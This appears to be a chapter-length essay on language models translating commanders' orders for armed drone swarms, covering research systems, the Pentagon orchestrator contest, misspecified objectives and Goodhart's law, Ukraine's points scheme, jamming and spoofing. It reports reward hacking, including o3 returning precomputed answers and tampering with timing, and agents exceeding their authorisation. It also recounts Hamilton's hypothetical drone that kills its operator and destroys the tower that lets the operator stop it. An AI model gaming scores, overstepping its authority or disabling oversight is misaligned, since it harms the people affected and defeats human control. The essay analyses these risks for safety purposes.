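CommandSwarm, by Majeed and Majid at the company SlimX.ai, limits the language model to arranging permitted actions and conditions into a behaviour tree. The system first translates a spoken or typed command into English, and a filter rejects commands that it classes as unsafe. The model then receives the command with the full list of permitted actions and conditions. A conventional program called a parser reads the resulting tree and does not run it if it is malformed or contains anything off the list. The commands are simple,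 such as wandering until a target appears, then approaching it and turning red.

Majeed and Majid compared eleven fairly small models and tested the most promising on 50 new commands. Without examples in the prompt, one model, Falcon3, produced no trees that the parser accepted. Further training on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees raised that to 72 percent. Putting two examples in the prompt helped the untrained model even more, raising its rate to 94 percent. The trained model reached 98 percent with two examples.

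These percentages measure only whether the trees had the right form. A tree that puts flying before checking for the clinic would pass, because all its parts are on the list. Trees that the parser rejects take up some of an operator's time, but trees that pass and do something she didn't ask for are dangerous, and Majeed and Majid did not count those. They measured how closely the trees resembled reference trees, but acknowledge that this does not establish whether two trees would behave alike. They leave scoring by task success to later work.

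Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) scored whole missions and gave the model much more freedom in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*. A user states the mission once, and the model runs it from takeoff to landing with no human in the loop. It reads the drones' positions and batteries, calls prepared functions such as "take off" or "go to", checks the result and chooses the next call. The researchers tested six models with ten simulated drones and ran each mission ten times per model.

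When the task was to form a star, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in six of the ten runs and GLM-4.7 in five. Two of the six models failed every run. The test was deliberately hard, because the software sent each drone to a distant place in the star so that the drones' paths were likely to cross. There were three collisions in GPT-5.2's runs and two in GLM-4.7's.

In a mission to cover a rectangle of land, GPT-5.2 succeeded in only two runs of ten, because it often brought the drones to the right positions but then failed to land them all and switch them off. Without the planning function that calculated those positions, it succeeded in all ten runs, but that test was far easier to pass. It required only that one drone take off and land inside the rectangle and that there be no collisions, so the difference in scores doesn't show that planning help is harmful.

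A watering mission is more relevant to orders that contain limits. The drones collected readings from four ground sensors, and the model had to start irrigation if average humidity was too low or the temperature too high. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each gathered all the readings in nine of ten runs but made the right decision in only four. Irrigation was the right answer about half the time, so a coin toss would have done about as well. GPT-5.2 tended to water when it should not have, and DeepSeek tended not to water when it should have. GLM-4.7 decided correctly every time, so the rule was not too hard for every language model. One line of ordinary code can compare a number with a threshold without error, so the limits on an armed swarm should be written in such code.

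Sautenkov and colleagues, most of them at the Skolkovo Institute in Moscow, reached a similar view after an error during development. In an early version of UAV-SwarmAgent, the language model wrote the code that divided up the routes. One model changed the scale of the map coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. In the road order, the same error could move the forbidden area off the clinic and onto an empty field. The finished system allocates routes with a fixed function that the model can call but not rewrite.

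The operator of that system types a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". The language model marks places to inspect on an older map of the area, the fixed function divides them among the drones, and a smaller model analyzes the drones' camera images. The swarm found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. All three language models tested were newer than those Iannoli and colleagues used, and they completed the planning every time, but the fixed function and the simpler task also helped. The system would probably succeed less often in practice, because Sautenkov and colleagues pasted the fires and oil slicks into satellite images and chose the detection settings using the same maps they tested on.

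In five of the eleven failures, the plan put no inspection point near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the picture model did not report it. The 96 percent success rate also does not reflect the false alarms in successful missions. A typical mission returned 37 pictures, and for wildfires the median share that showed the fire was 57 percent. At that rate, about 16 of the 37 pictures would be false alarms. Someone looking for a fire can sort through them, but an armed drone that acted on the same pictures would attack places where there was no target.

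### What the safeguards catch

A restricted vocabulary stops a language model from inventing actions. CommandSwarm uses a list of permitted parts, the Belgian system uses a menu of prepared tasks, and the other two systems use fixed functions. These restrictions make the systems less flexible, but De Cubber and Doroftei observe that a richer language needs more elaborate interpretation, which may make the system less predictable and give the operator more work. A restricted vocabulary doesn't stop the model from choosing a permitted action in the wrong place.

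Automatic checks can catch some of those errors. Iannoli and colleagues' software rejects a takeoff command unless it specifies a height above zero. UAV-SwarmAgent discards a set of inspection points if several of them are evenly spaced in a straight line, because real buildings are seldom arranged that way and the model has probably made the points up. For the road order, a check could reject any route across the clinic grounds.

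Some checks only send the model a written instruction. In Iannoli and colleagues' tests, the system told the model to look again when it declared a mission complete without verifying it or tried to finish while drones were still flying. The team wrote these instructions after watching earlier runs fail. They made the system more reliable, but a model can misread an instruction, so they are a weaker safeguard than a parser that can block the model's plan from running.

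Automatic checks cannot detect a plan that is valid but different from what the commander meant. If the translator writes 14:00 instead of 12:00 as the end of the road closure, the time is in the right format and every route is legal, so a person has to catch the error before launch. UAV-SwarmAgent shows the operator its inspection points on a map before the drones leave, and Majeed and Majid recommend operator approval for sensitive tasks in real use. None of the three projects tested whether operators notice mistakes.

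A map showing 480 shifts would be unreadable, so a commander would have to approve a summary. Conventional code should write the summary from the finished plan, in plain lines such as "all drones stop at 14:00", because a language model might give a fluent but mistaken back-brief.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator contest

In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a contest with DAWG and the Navy for a translator of this kind that could direct whole fleets. It offered up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of DAWG, wanted people to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language rather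 than click through menus. Companies had twelve days to enter. The contest would run in increasingly difficult rounds, and companies that failed a round would drop out.

Breaking Defense quotes two sample orders from the guidance to companies. The first tells five vessels to take up a formation. The second tells vehicles to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line, and a short behaviour tree could express it. The guidance also required the software to work when contact with the operator is intermittent, and to give operators a realistic picture of their communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". A display that shows a drone as under the operator's control ten minutes after its last message would break that rule.

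Some defence officials were uneasy about putting chatbot technology into weapons and wanted generative AI limited to translation, with no control over the drones' behaviour, according to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's model appeared in at least two successful entries. Two unnamed people said it would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in flying the swarm, integrating weapons or choosing targets.

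OpenAI's spokesperson promised less on the record. The spokesperson said that the company had made no bid of its own, that its involvement would be "cursory", and that if a partner won, OpenAI would ensure that any use of its tools followed its usage policies. The partners had chosen OpenAI's open-source model, the spokesperson said. A contractor can run such a model on its own computers, which makes a policy harder to enforce than on a service that OpenAI runs itself. One entry, led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition, assigned control of the drones to software from Noda AI, but a diagram in the same document placed OpenAI's model inside the "Orchestrator", between the human and the machines. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI accepted no comparable limit and were working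 on the whole project.

Whether "translation only" is a real limit depends on the order. An order to move all the uncrewed boats five kilometres east, another of the Pentagon's examples, leaves a translator almost nothing to decide. But to translate "Keep the road closed", the model must decide what closed means, how many drones to send and what they should do about a stalled tractor. Donovan wants orders that state effects, which pushes the contest towards orders like this one. The officials' limit could work for the road order if people first filled in the nine fields and the model only converted them. If the model fills in the fields itself, it is already shaping how the drones behave. This matters more in the later rounds, which the Pentagon's description extends to "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally to "launch to termination".

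The contest was supposed to take six months, but on 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the department announced only that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the statement, in which the department names no winners, gives no scores and promises results when the contest ends. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload. The department has not published results, so the public cannot yet tell how often an orchestrator misread an order or whether anyone noticed.

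Other purchases are already being planned on the expectation that the software will arrive. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Opens SWAP-USV Sprint 2 for Maritime Counter-Air Systems* describes a contest for armed uncrewed boats, with entries due on 29 November. The contest calls for control systems compatible with the Orchestrator and a human in the loop for arming, firing and aborting.

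## Why a swarm can meet its stated objective and defeat its purpose

Software that allocates 240 drones chooses among a vast number of possible plans by scoring each one with a formula, called an objective function, and picking the plan with the highest score. The brigade commander's order contains no formula, so an engineer has to write one. Her goal is often hard to measure, so the engineer substitutes a proxy, a quantity that the drones can measure and that normally goes along with the goal. If the formula omits part of what the commander meant, the objective is misspecified. The software still maximises the formula, no drone malfunctions, and the mission report shows a high score.

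### A score for the road order

The commander wants the road closed for the six hours of the crossing. Closure is hard to measure because it largely means vehicles not coming. Suppose the engineer instead scores each plan by the number of armoured vehicles it is expected to destroy, since wrecks are easy to count, and the software produces two candidate plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
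| Vehicles destroyed | 30 | 6 |
| Hours the road stays closed | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Score | 30 | 6 |

Under Plan A, the drones chase armoured vehicles out of the area and destroy 30 of the roughly 40 expected, but leave the road open for two hours. That gives the surviving ten or so plenty of time to drive the 12 kilometres to the bridge. Under Plan B, the drones stay over the road. Six vehicles try to get through and fail, and the other 34 turn back or never set out. The commander would choose Plan B without hesitating, but the software chooses Plan A because it scores five times as much.

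Her order named an area, but that rules out Plan A only if the software treats the area as a limit on where the drones may go. An engineer could just as reasonably have read it as the area to watch. Even with the drones confined to the road, the score would favour the wrong behaviour. A tank whose crew sees the drones and turns round adds nothing to the score, and a closure so effective that no tank tried the road would score zero.

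Counting hours of closure instead of wrecks puts Plan B ahead, six hours to four. This is a better proxy, but a plan that blocks the road with burning vehicles at half past six and leaves the villagers without a road at noon still gets the highest score. The engineer could add terms for the road surface, civilian delay and so on, but each new term covers only a problem that somebody has thought of.

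### Penalties and constraints

The wreck count also ignores civilians. An engineer might repair it with a penalty:

> score = vehicles destroyed − 5 × expected civilian casualties

Suppose Plan C destroys 30 vehicles and is expected to cause three civilian casualties. It scores 30 − 15 = 15, which still beats Plan B's score of 6 with no casualties, because the penalty lets a plan offset each casualty by destroying five more vehicles.

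Any penalty above eight points per casualty reverses this result. At nine, Plan C scores only 3. But a plan that destroyed all 40 vehicles with the same three casualties would score 13 and beat Plan B. The penalty has to exceed 34 to stop every plan with one expected casualty from beating Plan B, and a plan with a one-in-ten chance of a casualty would still lose only a tenth of that. A penalty of 1,000 is too high. If Plan B carries even a 1 percent chance of one casualty, it loses ten points and scores below zero, so the best-scoring plan is to leave the drones on the ground while the armour drives to the bridge.

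Flight software has the same weakness. Many swarm controllers calculate a separate push for each goal (reach the destination, avoid collisions, stay in formation) and add the pushes together. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulated five drones making a delivery. When one drone had a false position, the combined push on another drone toward the destination and the formation outweighed the push away from an obstacle, and that second drone flew into the obstacle.

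With a constraint, the software instead discards every plan that violates it before comparing scores, so it rejects Plan C however many vehicles the plan would destroy. The commander can also state a constraint without deciding how many destroyed vehicles would justify losing a life. The road order treats its prohibitions as constraints, since they hold whatever happens to the other priorities. A constraint still requires a number, because with about 400 civilian vehicles on the road, every plan that uses force carries some risk, and someone has to decide how small a risk to treat as zero.

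The software can check a constraint only against its own estimate of the risk. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, 900 of which endanger civilians, and the estimate wrongly clears one in every hundred of the dangerous plans. Nine dangerous plans then pass the check, along with the 100 safe ones. Dangerous plans may well destroy more vehicles, because they allow force in the middle of traffic. If so, the highest-scoring plan, which the swarm carries out, is probably one of the nine, even though the check rejected 99 percent of the dangerous plans.

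*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this problem a mathematical form. A planner uses a model of the world to predict what each plan will lead to. The paper defines the model as exploitable if it ranks one plan above another when the reverse is true. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable in large sets of plans, and the paper finds no general guarantee against them in short lists either. For a looser definition that tolerates small errors, it does derive a safe planning horizon, a limit on how far ahead the planner can look. In the road order, a prediction of where the civilian cars will be in ten seconds deserves far more trust than a prediction made at dawn of where they will be at ten o'clock. The software should therefore run the check when it makes the plan and again immediately before any use of force.

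### Goodhart's law

Economists described this problem before engineers did. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which call for different remedies.

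Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. A measured score is the true value plus noise, so choosing the highest score partly selects for lucky noise. Suppose the road plans are worth 50 on average, and the errors in their scores are as large as the real differences between them. About half of any plan's lead over the average is then luck, so a plan that scores 80 is probably worth about 65. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this seems the easiest form to beat, because a statistician can discount high scores. The commander can then better estimate how much closure to expect, but the same plan will still rank first if all the scores are equally noisy.

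Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it was observed. In an exercise with ten enemy vehicles, the swarm that destroyed the most may also have kept the road closed best, since it met them all on the road. To destroy 30, it has to leave the road to look for them. Plan A fails in this way, and no amount of data from small exercises would have revealed the problem.

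In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises the measure by changing students' grades, without teaching them anything. If the road order's score fell each time a drone sighted armour on the road, a plan that pointed the cameras at the fields would score higher.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. An enemy who learns what a swarm counts can deceive it with decoys. The problem can also come from one's own side. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Manheim and Garrabrant doubt the story but keep the name "cobra effect" for incentives that backfire this way.

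How much harm results depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that long-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are uncommon but not negligible, favour the strong form. A recogniser has long-tailed errors if it usually miscounts by one vehicle but occasionally mistakes a convoy of tractors for armour. A search for the plan that targets the most armour will then tend to choose one that targets the tractors, because the recogniser counts them as armour.

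### Body counts in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had no front line by which to judge who was winning. Their strategy was attrition, killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so they counted bodies. Senior officers also judged their subordinates by the count, which gave units a reason to exaggerate it and, worse, to count any dead Vietnamese as an enemy.

In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division claimed 10,899 enemy dead in the Mekong Delta. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen dead it claimed. An internal report by the Army's inspector general later put civilian casualties at perhaps 5,000 to 7,000. For his book *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed American generals who had served in Vietnam. Only 2 percent considered the body count a valid measure of progress,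 and most said that units often inflated it.

False reports are the military equivalent of the teacher's altered grades, and killing civilians to raise the count is a cobra effect. Honest counting would not have saved the strategy, because North Vietnam could limit its losses by avoiding battle and kept finding recruits.

### Points for drone units in Ukraine

Ukraine's leaders have set a similar target. In January 2026 President Zelensky named about 50,000 Russian losses a month as the "optimal level", because it would exceed the number of reinforcements, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). But the counting is much stricter than it was in Vietnam. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, which began as a pilot in August 2024, a drone unit uploads video of each hit and officials verify it. The unit then receives e-Points to spend on drones and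 other equipment in an online store called Brave1 Market. By April 2026 about 95 percent of drone units had joined, The Kyiv Independent reported.

The first points list rewarded drone crews far more for hitting tanks and rocket launchers than for hitting soldiers. Shevko (2025) writes in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, an opinion piece for The New Voice of Ukraine, that a destroyed tank earned 40 points and an infantryman 3. Some crews chased armoured personnel carriers and ignored infantry who were getting dangerously close. After heated monthly meetings between drone commanders and the commander-in-chief, the value of an infantryman rose to 6 points and then to 12.

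Shevko already gives the figure of 12 in June 2025, but The Washington Post dates the doubling to that autumn. By then, Russian commanders had pulled their vehicles back from the front and were sending small groups forward on foot, so even rewards that had once been set correctly would have been out of date.

The points system also undervalued enemy drone pilots. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a Ukrainian officer and drone pilot, complained to Shevko that a skilled Russian drone operator was worth 3.2 points, about a quarter as many as an infantryman, despite being far more dangerous. That August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put a drone operator at 25 points and a tank at only 8. Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* reports examples in which Brave1's director still uses 40 points for a destroyed tank and 20 for an immobilised one. The current list is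 classified, so outsiders can't tell which figures applied when. Aeronaut.media also reports 120 points for using a drone to capture a Russian soldier, which reflects a different need, since Ukraine can exchange captured soldiers for its own prisoners.

The scheme also rewards only what someone can film. A crew usually needs footage from the attacking drone and from a second drone watching the result. A member of one regiment told Shevko that his crews flew 10 or 15 kilometres behind the Russian lines, where they could not confirm their hits, and earned nothing for them. Ukraine's defence ministry later planned to vary points by strike distance, partly to push crews towards Russian supply routes, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. The ministry has since extended the scheme to snipers, mobile air-defence teams and army aviation,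 and added a multiplier for innovative uses of drones, according to its *Updated e-Points system*. In December 2026, small air-defence units learned that a jet-powered Geran would earn them five times as much as an ordinary Shahed (Бондаренко, 2026, *В пять раз больше мотивации*).

Competition for points has had side effects that changing the points for each target can't easily remove. Some units kept intelligence from their neighbours, and others moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, which left positions exposed. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blames selfish commanders for this and defends the points. He describes two commanders who had destroyed three vehicles together, one of them disputed, and who each insisted that the other take the credit. His defence has some force, because officers who care about the war can choose not to exploit a bad score, but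 it doesn't apply to software that maximises the score.

LB.ua's *Від початку року Сили оборони дронами уразили понад мільйон ворожих цілей* (2026) reports that verified drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. Units hit more of what the scheme rewards, or filmed more of it, but the figures can't show how much the points contributed, because Ukraine was also fielding new drones and Russia was sending more men on foot. The analyst Michael Kofman told The Washington Post that Russia could not build up reserves at this rate of loss, but that killing infantry would not be enough to win the war.

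Two US Army lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the scheme has a legal benefit, because compulsory video leaves a record that investigators can examine and that may deter crimes. They concede that a unit short of equipment might strike on incomplete intelligence and might not submit doubtful footage. If units withheld such footage, the record would omit the worst strikes.

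Ukraine's proxy has lasted because people keep correcting it. Crews complained, generals argued, and the ministry changed the point values over months. The road order lasts only six hours, and a swarm could leave the road open for two of them before anyone questioned the score.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Computer scientists use the term reward hacking for software that earns a high score on a proxy while doing badly at the real task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let π and π′ be two policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, and let J₁ and J₂ be their expected totals on the true goal and on the proxy. The pair of scores is hackable if there are two policies for which

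> J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Let π be Plan A and π′ be Plan B. Plan A produces fewer hours of closure than Plan B (4 against 6) but more wrecks (30 against 6). One such reversal is enough to make the wreck count hackable.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows how little a score can safely omit. An owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at one point each. If the robot's score counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers an outcome the owner values less, and the worst result is a dirty kitchen. If the score counts only the attic, the robot will prefer a clean attic (worth one point to the owner) to a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth two). An omission is harmless only if the omitted things together matter no more than any one thing the score includes. For the road order, a formula that omits the villages, the clinic and the state of the road fails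 that test.

If the software can vary its behaviour continuously, for instance by adjusting the probability of each action, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does or gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when judged against broad human values.

When the list of policies is finite, there is at least one unhackable proxy that differs from the true goal and still ranks some policies above others, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies. This proxy need not be a simpler version of the goal, though, and some goals have no safe simplification. The result seems to favour the menus of rehearsed behaviours that some swarm designers prefer, but even a short menu produces too many combinations to search for cases where the proxy reverses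 the true goal's ranking. If each of 240 drones can perform any of ten behaviours, there are 10²⁴⁰ combinations. The proof also constructs the safe proxy from the true goal, which the engineer doesn't have.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because a proxy fails it if there is even a single reversal, which the software might never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical standard, which counts a case as reward hacking only when the optimised policy does worse than a baseline policy on the true goal. For the road order, the baseline could be a fixed timetable of patrols. If the timetable keeps the road closed for five hours and Plan A for four, the commander would have done better without the optimiser. Testers can make that comparison in simulation, provided they measure how long the road stays closed and not the number of wrecks.

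Evidence from AI systems has grown stronger since these definitions appeared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the language models in its experiments too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, but warned that this could change. It had changed by June 2025. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, described asking OpenAI's o3 model to write a faster program. The model's code found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timing. In August 2026 METR reported that many AI agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do in a test that July.

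Those were computing tasks that involved no weapons. The example so far from simulated swarms is more modest, and in it the researchers' own test was a weak proxy for coverage. In the easier of Iannoli and colleagues' two area-coverage tests, a single drone could pass while leaving nearly all of the ground unseen.

### Colonel Hamilton's hypothetical drone

The most famous story about a military drone with a misspecified objective describes an event that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that earned points for destroying targets. Its operator sometimes refused permission, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator. In the version Gizmodo quotes, the drone responded by destroying the communication tower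 that let the operator stop it.

News outlets reported this as a simulation. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, then published a correction, which Daily Kos reproduced in *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run such a test, though he thought the outcome plausible.

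As a thought experiment, it illustrates two design errors. First, the trainers penalized one bad action but not another with the same effect, and the software found the second. Second, the drone could attack when it received no answer. If it had needed a "yes" before each attack, cutting the link would not have let it attack. The road order works that way in doubtful cases, since it forbids force until an answer comes. However, jamming can then stop the swarm as well.

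Current weapons like the Russian Molniya don't plan freely enough to behave like Hamilton's drone, so his story is a poor guide to their dangers. The Molniya's software follows a patch of contrast until impact. It has no "attack the tower" action and can't predict what an operator will do next. Engineers can list everything such a weapon can do and check for reversals by hand.

It does not cover the people who tune the software, because they can do the searching themselves. Suppose a force compares two recognisers for the road order by the number of vehicles each destroys in trials. One refers roughly every tenth vehicle to a person, or 44 in a mission. The other refers roughly every fiftieth, or about nine. The second spends less time waiting for answers and will probably score higher, whether or not its confidence is justified. After a few such choices, the rule about asking a person is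 still in the order but seldom applies.

The reply fails completely once the software composes its own plans from many possible actions and can predict how people's interventions will affect its score. Engineers who train such a system by rewarding results no longer have a short list of behaviours to inspect. The Pentagon's orchestrator contest moves in that direction, since its orders are meant to state desired effects. A designer can keep part of the protection by putting the prohibitions and the approval requirement in separate code that the planner cannot alter, though that code will still depend on data from the drones' cameras and radios.

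## What battle does to a well-stated objective

Suppose the engineers have corrected the software for the road order so that its score counts hours of closure instead of wrecks, and have made the prohibitions constraints in code that the planner cannot alter. The swarm can still do the wrong thing, because it acts on data from its radios, navigation receivers and cameras, and the enemy will try to falsify that data or cut it off.

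### When the link fails

Drones in Ukraine routinely lose communication with their supervisors, which is known as a lost link. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both sides have worked on machine vision since at least mid-2023, Ukraine largely because jammed drones were not reaching their targets. The newsletter Trench Art reports that AI guidance spread widely among short-range attack drones in 2025 and among longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot recalls a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and says his unit could not have hit it without the software.

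The best-known figures come from CSIS's March 2025 report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so one or two drones could do a job that had taken eight or nine. The gain is probably real, though manufacturers have an interest in reporting it and a "hit" could mean landing within a reasonable radius. One of Euromaidan Press's sources says the hit rate keeps falling, which may also be true if defences are improving and most drones still lack the software.

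When the link fails, a drone can detect only that no message has arrived for some number of seconds. The cause may be a jammer, a hill, a broken radio or the supervisor's death. The drone then follows whichever of four basic policies its programmers or operators chose before launch. Suppose jamming cuts off the road-order swarm from 09:00 to noon, and about 200 civilian and 20 armoured vehicles are due in that time.

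| Policy | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | High: the road opens whenever the enemy jams | Low, mainly from crashes on the way home |
| Wait in place for the link | Moderate at first, then high as batteries run down | Low if the weapons stay locked during the wait |
| Continue the mission | Lowest, as long as the order still fits | Highest: about 200 civilian vehicles pass with nobody to correct a mistake |
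| Disarm but keep watching | High: armour can drive through, though cameras still record it | Low, but the drone still carries explosives if it falls |

If a swarm waits for a lost link to return, half of the drones in the air must leave within thirty minutes, because each has an hour on watch and their shifts are staggered. Fresh drones can replace them only if the rotation continues without the link.

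Continuing an attack after the link fails is easier to defend when a person has already chosen the target, as when a Molniya's operator locks on beforehand. The Kyiv Independent reports that this "last-mile" guidance is now fairly standard on Ukraine's small attack drones too. CSIS puts the average recognition range in combat at about one kilometre, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 36 seconds. A car may pull alongside the target in that time, but the pilot's judgement is still fairly recent. When a drone keeps searching a road for three hours, there is no such judgement behind its attack.

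Some drones are launched with no link to their operators. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent a Molniya with no antenna towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, as Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Its software chose the exact aim point, most likely the propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way and killed three people. The case is weak evidence about target recognition, because the operators had already chosen a civilian site and the drone failed to clear a building rather than mistaking one object for another. But without a link, nobody could have turned the drone away from the people near the wall.

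The risk grows with distance. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error and threaten friendly forces or civilians. In August 2026 a drone with a large explosive charge blew up in Bulgaria, which is not at war. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 8, 2026* (2026) reports that the Bulgarian defence minister saw no reason to think the incident was intentional. The cause was unclear, but a stray armed drone is dangerous wherever it lands, even if its software has locked the weapon.

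For the road order, a mix of policies works better than any single one. A drone could finish an attack that a person had approved seconds earlier, then keep watching with its weapon locked until it had to return because its battery was low. This leaves open how soon the weapon should lock.

### Why authority to use force should expire

A stop order has to travel over the same radio link that the enemy is jamming. If the swarm may use force until someone tells it to stop, the commander can't stop it just when she can no longer see what it is doing. Under an expiring authority, the swarm may use force for, say, ten minutes, and a person must renew the permission before it runs out. If no renewal arrives, each drone locks its weapon, and it needs only a clock to do so.

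The duration of the permission limits how much can go wrong. In ten minutes, about 12 vehicles use the road, 11 of them civilian. In an hour, about 73 use it, 67 of them civilian. If the permission lasted until noon and the link failed at 09:00, the swarm would assess 220 vehicles without supervision.

A person has to send the renewal after checking that the order still makes sense. If a computer at headquarters sent it automatically every few minutes, the swarm would stay armed after its supervisor had been killed or fallen asleep.

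An enemy who learned of the rule could disarm the swarm by jamming it. With a ten-minute permission, he would need 28 minutes of jamming to get a column through, ten for the permission to expire and 18 to drive the 12 kilometres to the bridge at 40 kilometres an hour. A one-hour permission would raise the jamming time to 78 minutes, but would expose another 56 civilian vehicles to unsupervised force each time the link failed.

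This objection is serious, and the commander can only partly address it. A renewal is a very short message, so it may get through on a link too weak for video, and the 20 spare drones can relay it. She can also post anti-tank crews at the bridge so that the swarm isn't the brigade's only protection. The crews could treat the loss of the link as a warning that armour may be coming.

Permission to attack that never expires also helps an enemy with a jammer, because he can stop the brigade from calling off an attack on the wrong vehicles. Where civilian vehicles outnumber armoured ones ten to one, a short permission is better. Over open sea, against warships far from other traffic, a commander could reasonably let the permission last for hours.

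### False positions

Jamming can stop a drone from determining its position, but the drone can detect that. False position data is worse because it looks normal and the drone treats it as true by default. The ban on the clinic grounds then doesn't protect them, because the drone checks the ban against the wrong position.

In a swarm, the error can also spread to other drones, as it did in the simulated delivery by Yao and colleagues. They used automated tools to search simulated missions for more such cases, including ones in which a drone merely stopped making progress. Their first tool found such a case in 48.8 percent of missions under one common method of controlling a swarm, and in none under another. An improved tool found them in 60.2 and 86.5 percent of missions under the two methods. The rates were higher for larger swarms, which is a bad sign for a force of 240. These rates count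 missions with a weakness that an automated search could find, so an enemy with less information would probably succeed less often.

A drone with a false position can cause another drone to crash, so investigators who examine the wreck may find nothing wrong with it. If a drone's position reading conflicts with data from its camera, its other sensors or neighbouring drones, the commander would want it to lock its weapon and report the conflict, even if that leaves a gap in surveillance.

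Navigation trials also go out of date quickly. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* (2026) reports a comparison of satellite images from two parts of the front. In 2025, Russian glide bombs near Selidovo struck the tree lines where troops shelter only 1.3 times as often as chance would predict. In 2026, near Mala Tokmachka, the figure was about 2 to 3.5 times. The researchers credit antennas that resist jamming. The comparison is imperfect because the two places differ, but swarm planners should not assume that either side's jamming will work as it did a year ago.

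### Decoys and unfamiliar scenes

Ukrainian dummies of rocket launchers and radars regularly trick Russian drone operators into wasting ammunition, and machine vision has proved even easier to deceive, according to Breaking Defense. The software checks only whether an image resembles a category it has learned. If there is a match, it reports a target by default, and the swarm may then send a drone to attack painted wood. The commander would rather save the drone, and she doesn't want a row of dummies to draw her watchers away from the road.

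CSIS says AI can spot decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. Both claims can be true if the software does well against the kinds of decoy in its training data and badly against new ones. That would also explain why Ukrainian developers keep retraining their models.

Civilians use deception too. People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports. A family that ties mattresses and a tarpaulin over their van for ordinary reasons might also make it look less like the vans in the training data.

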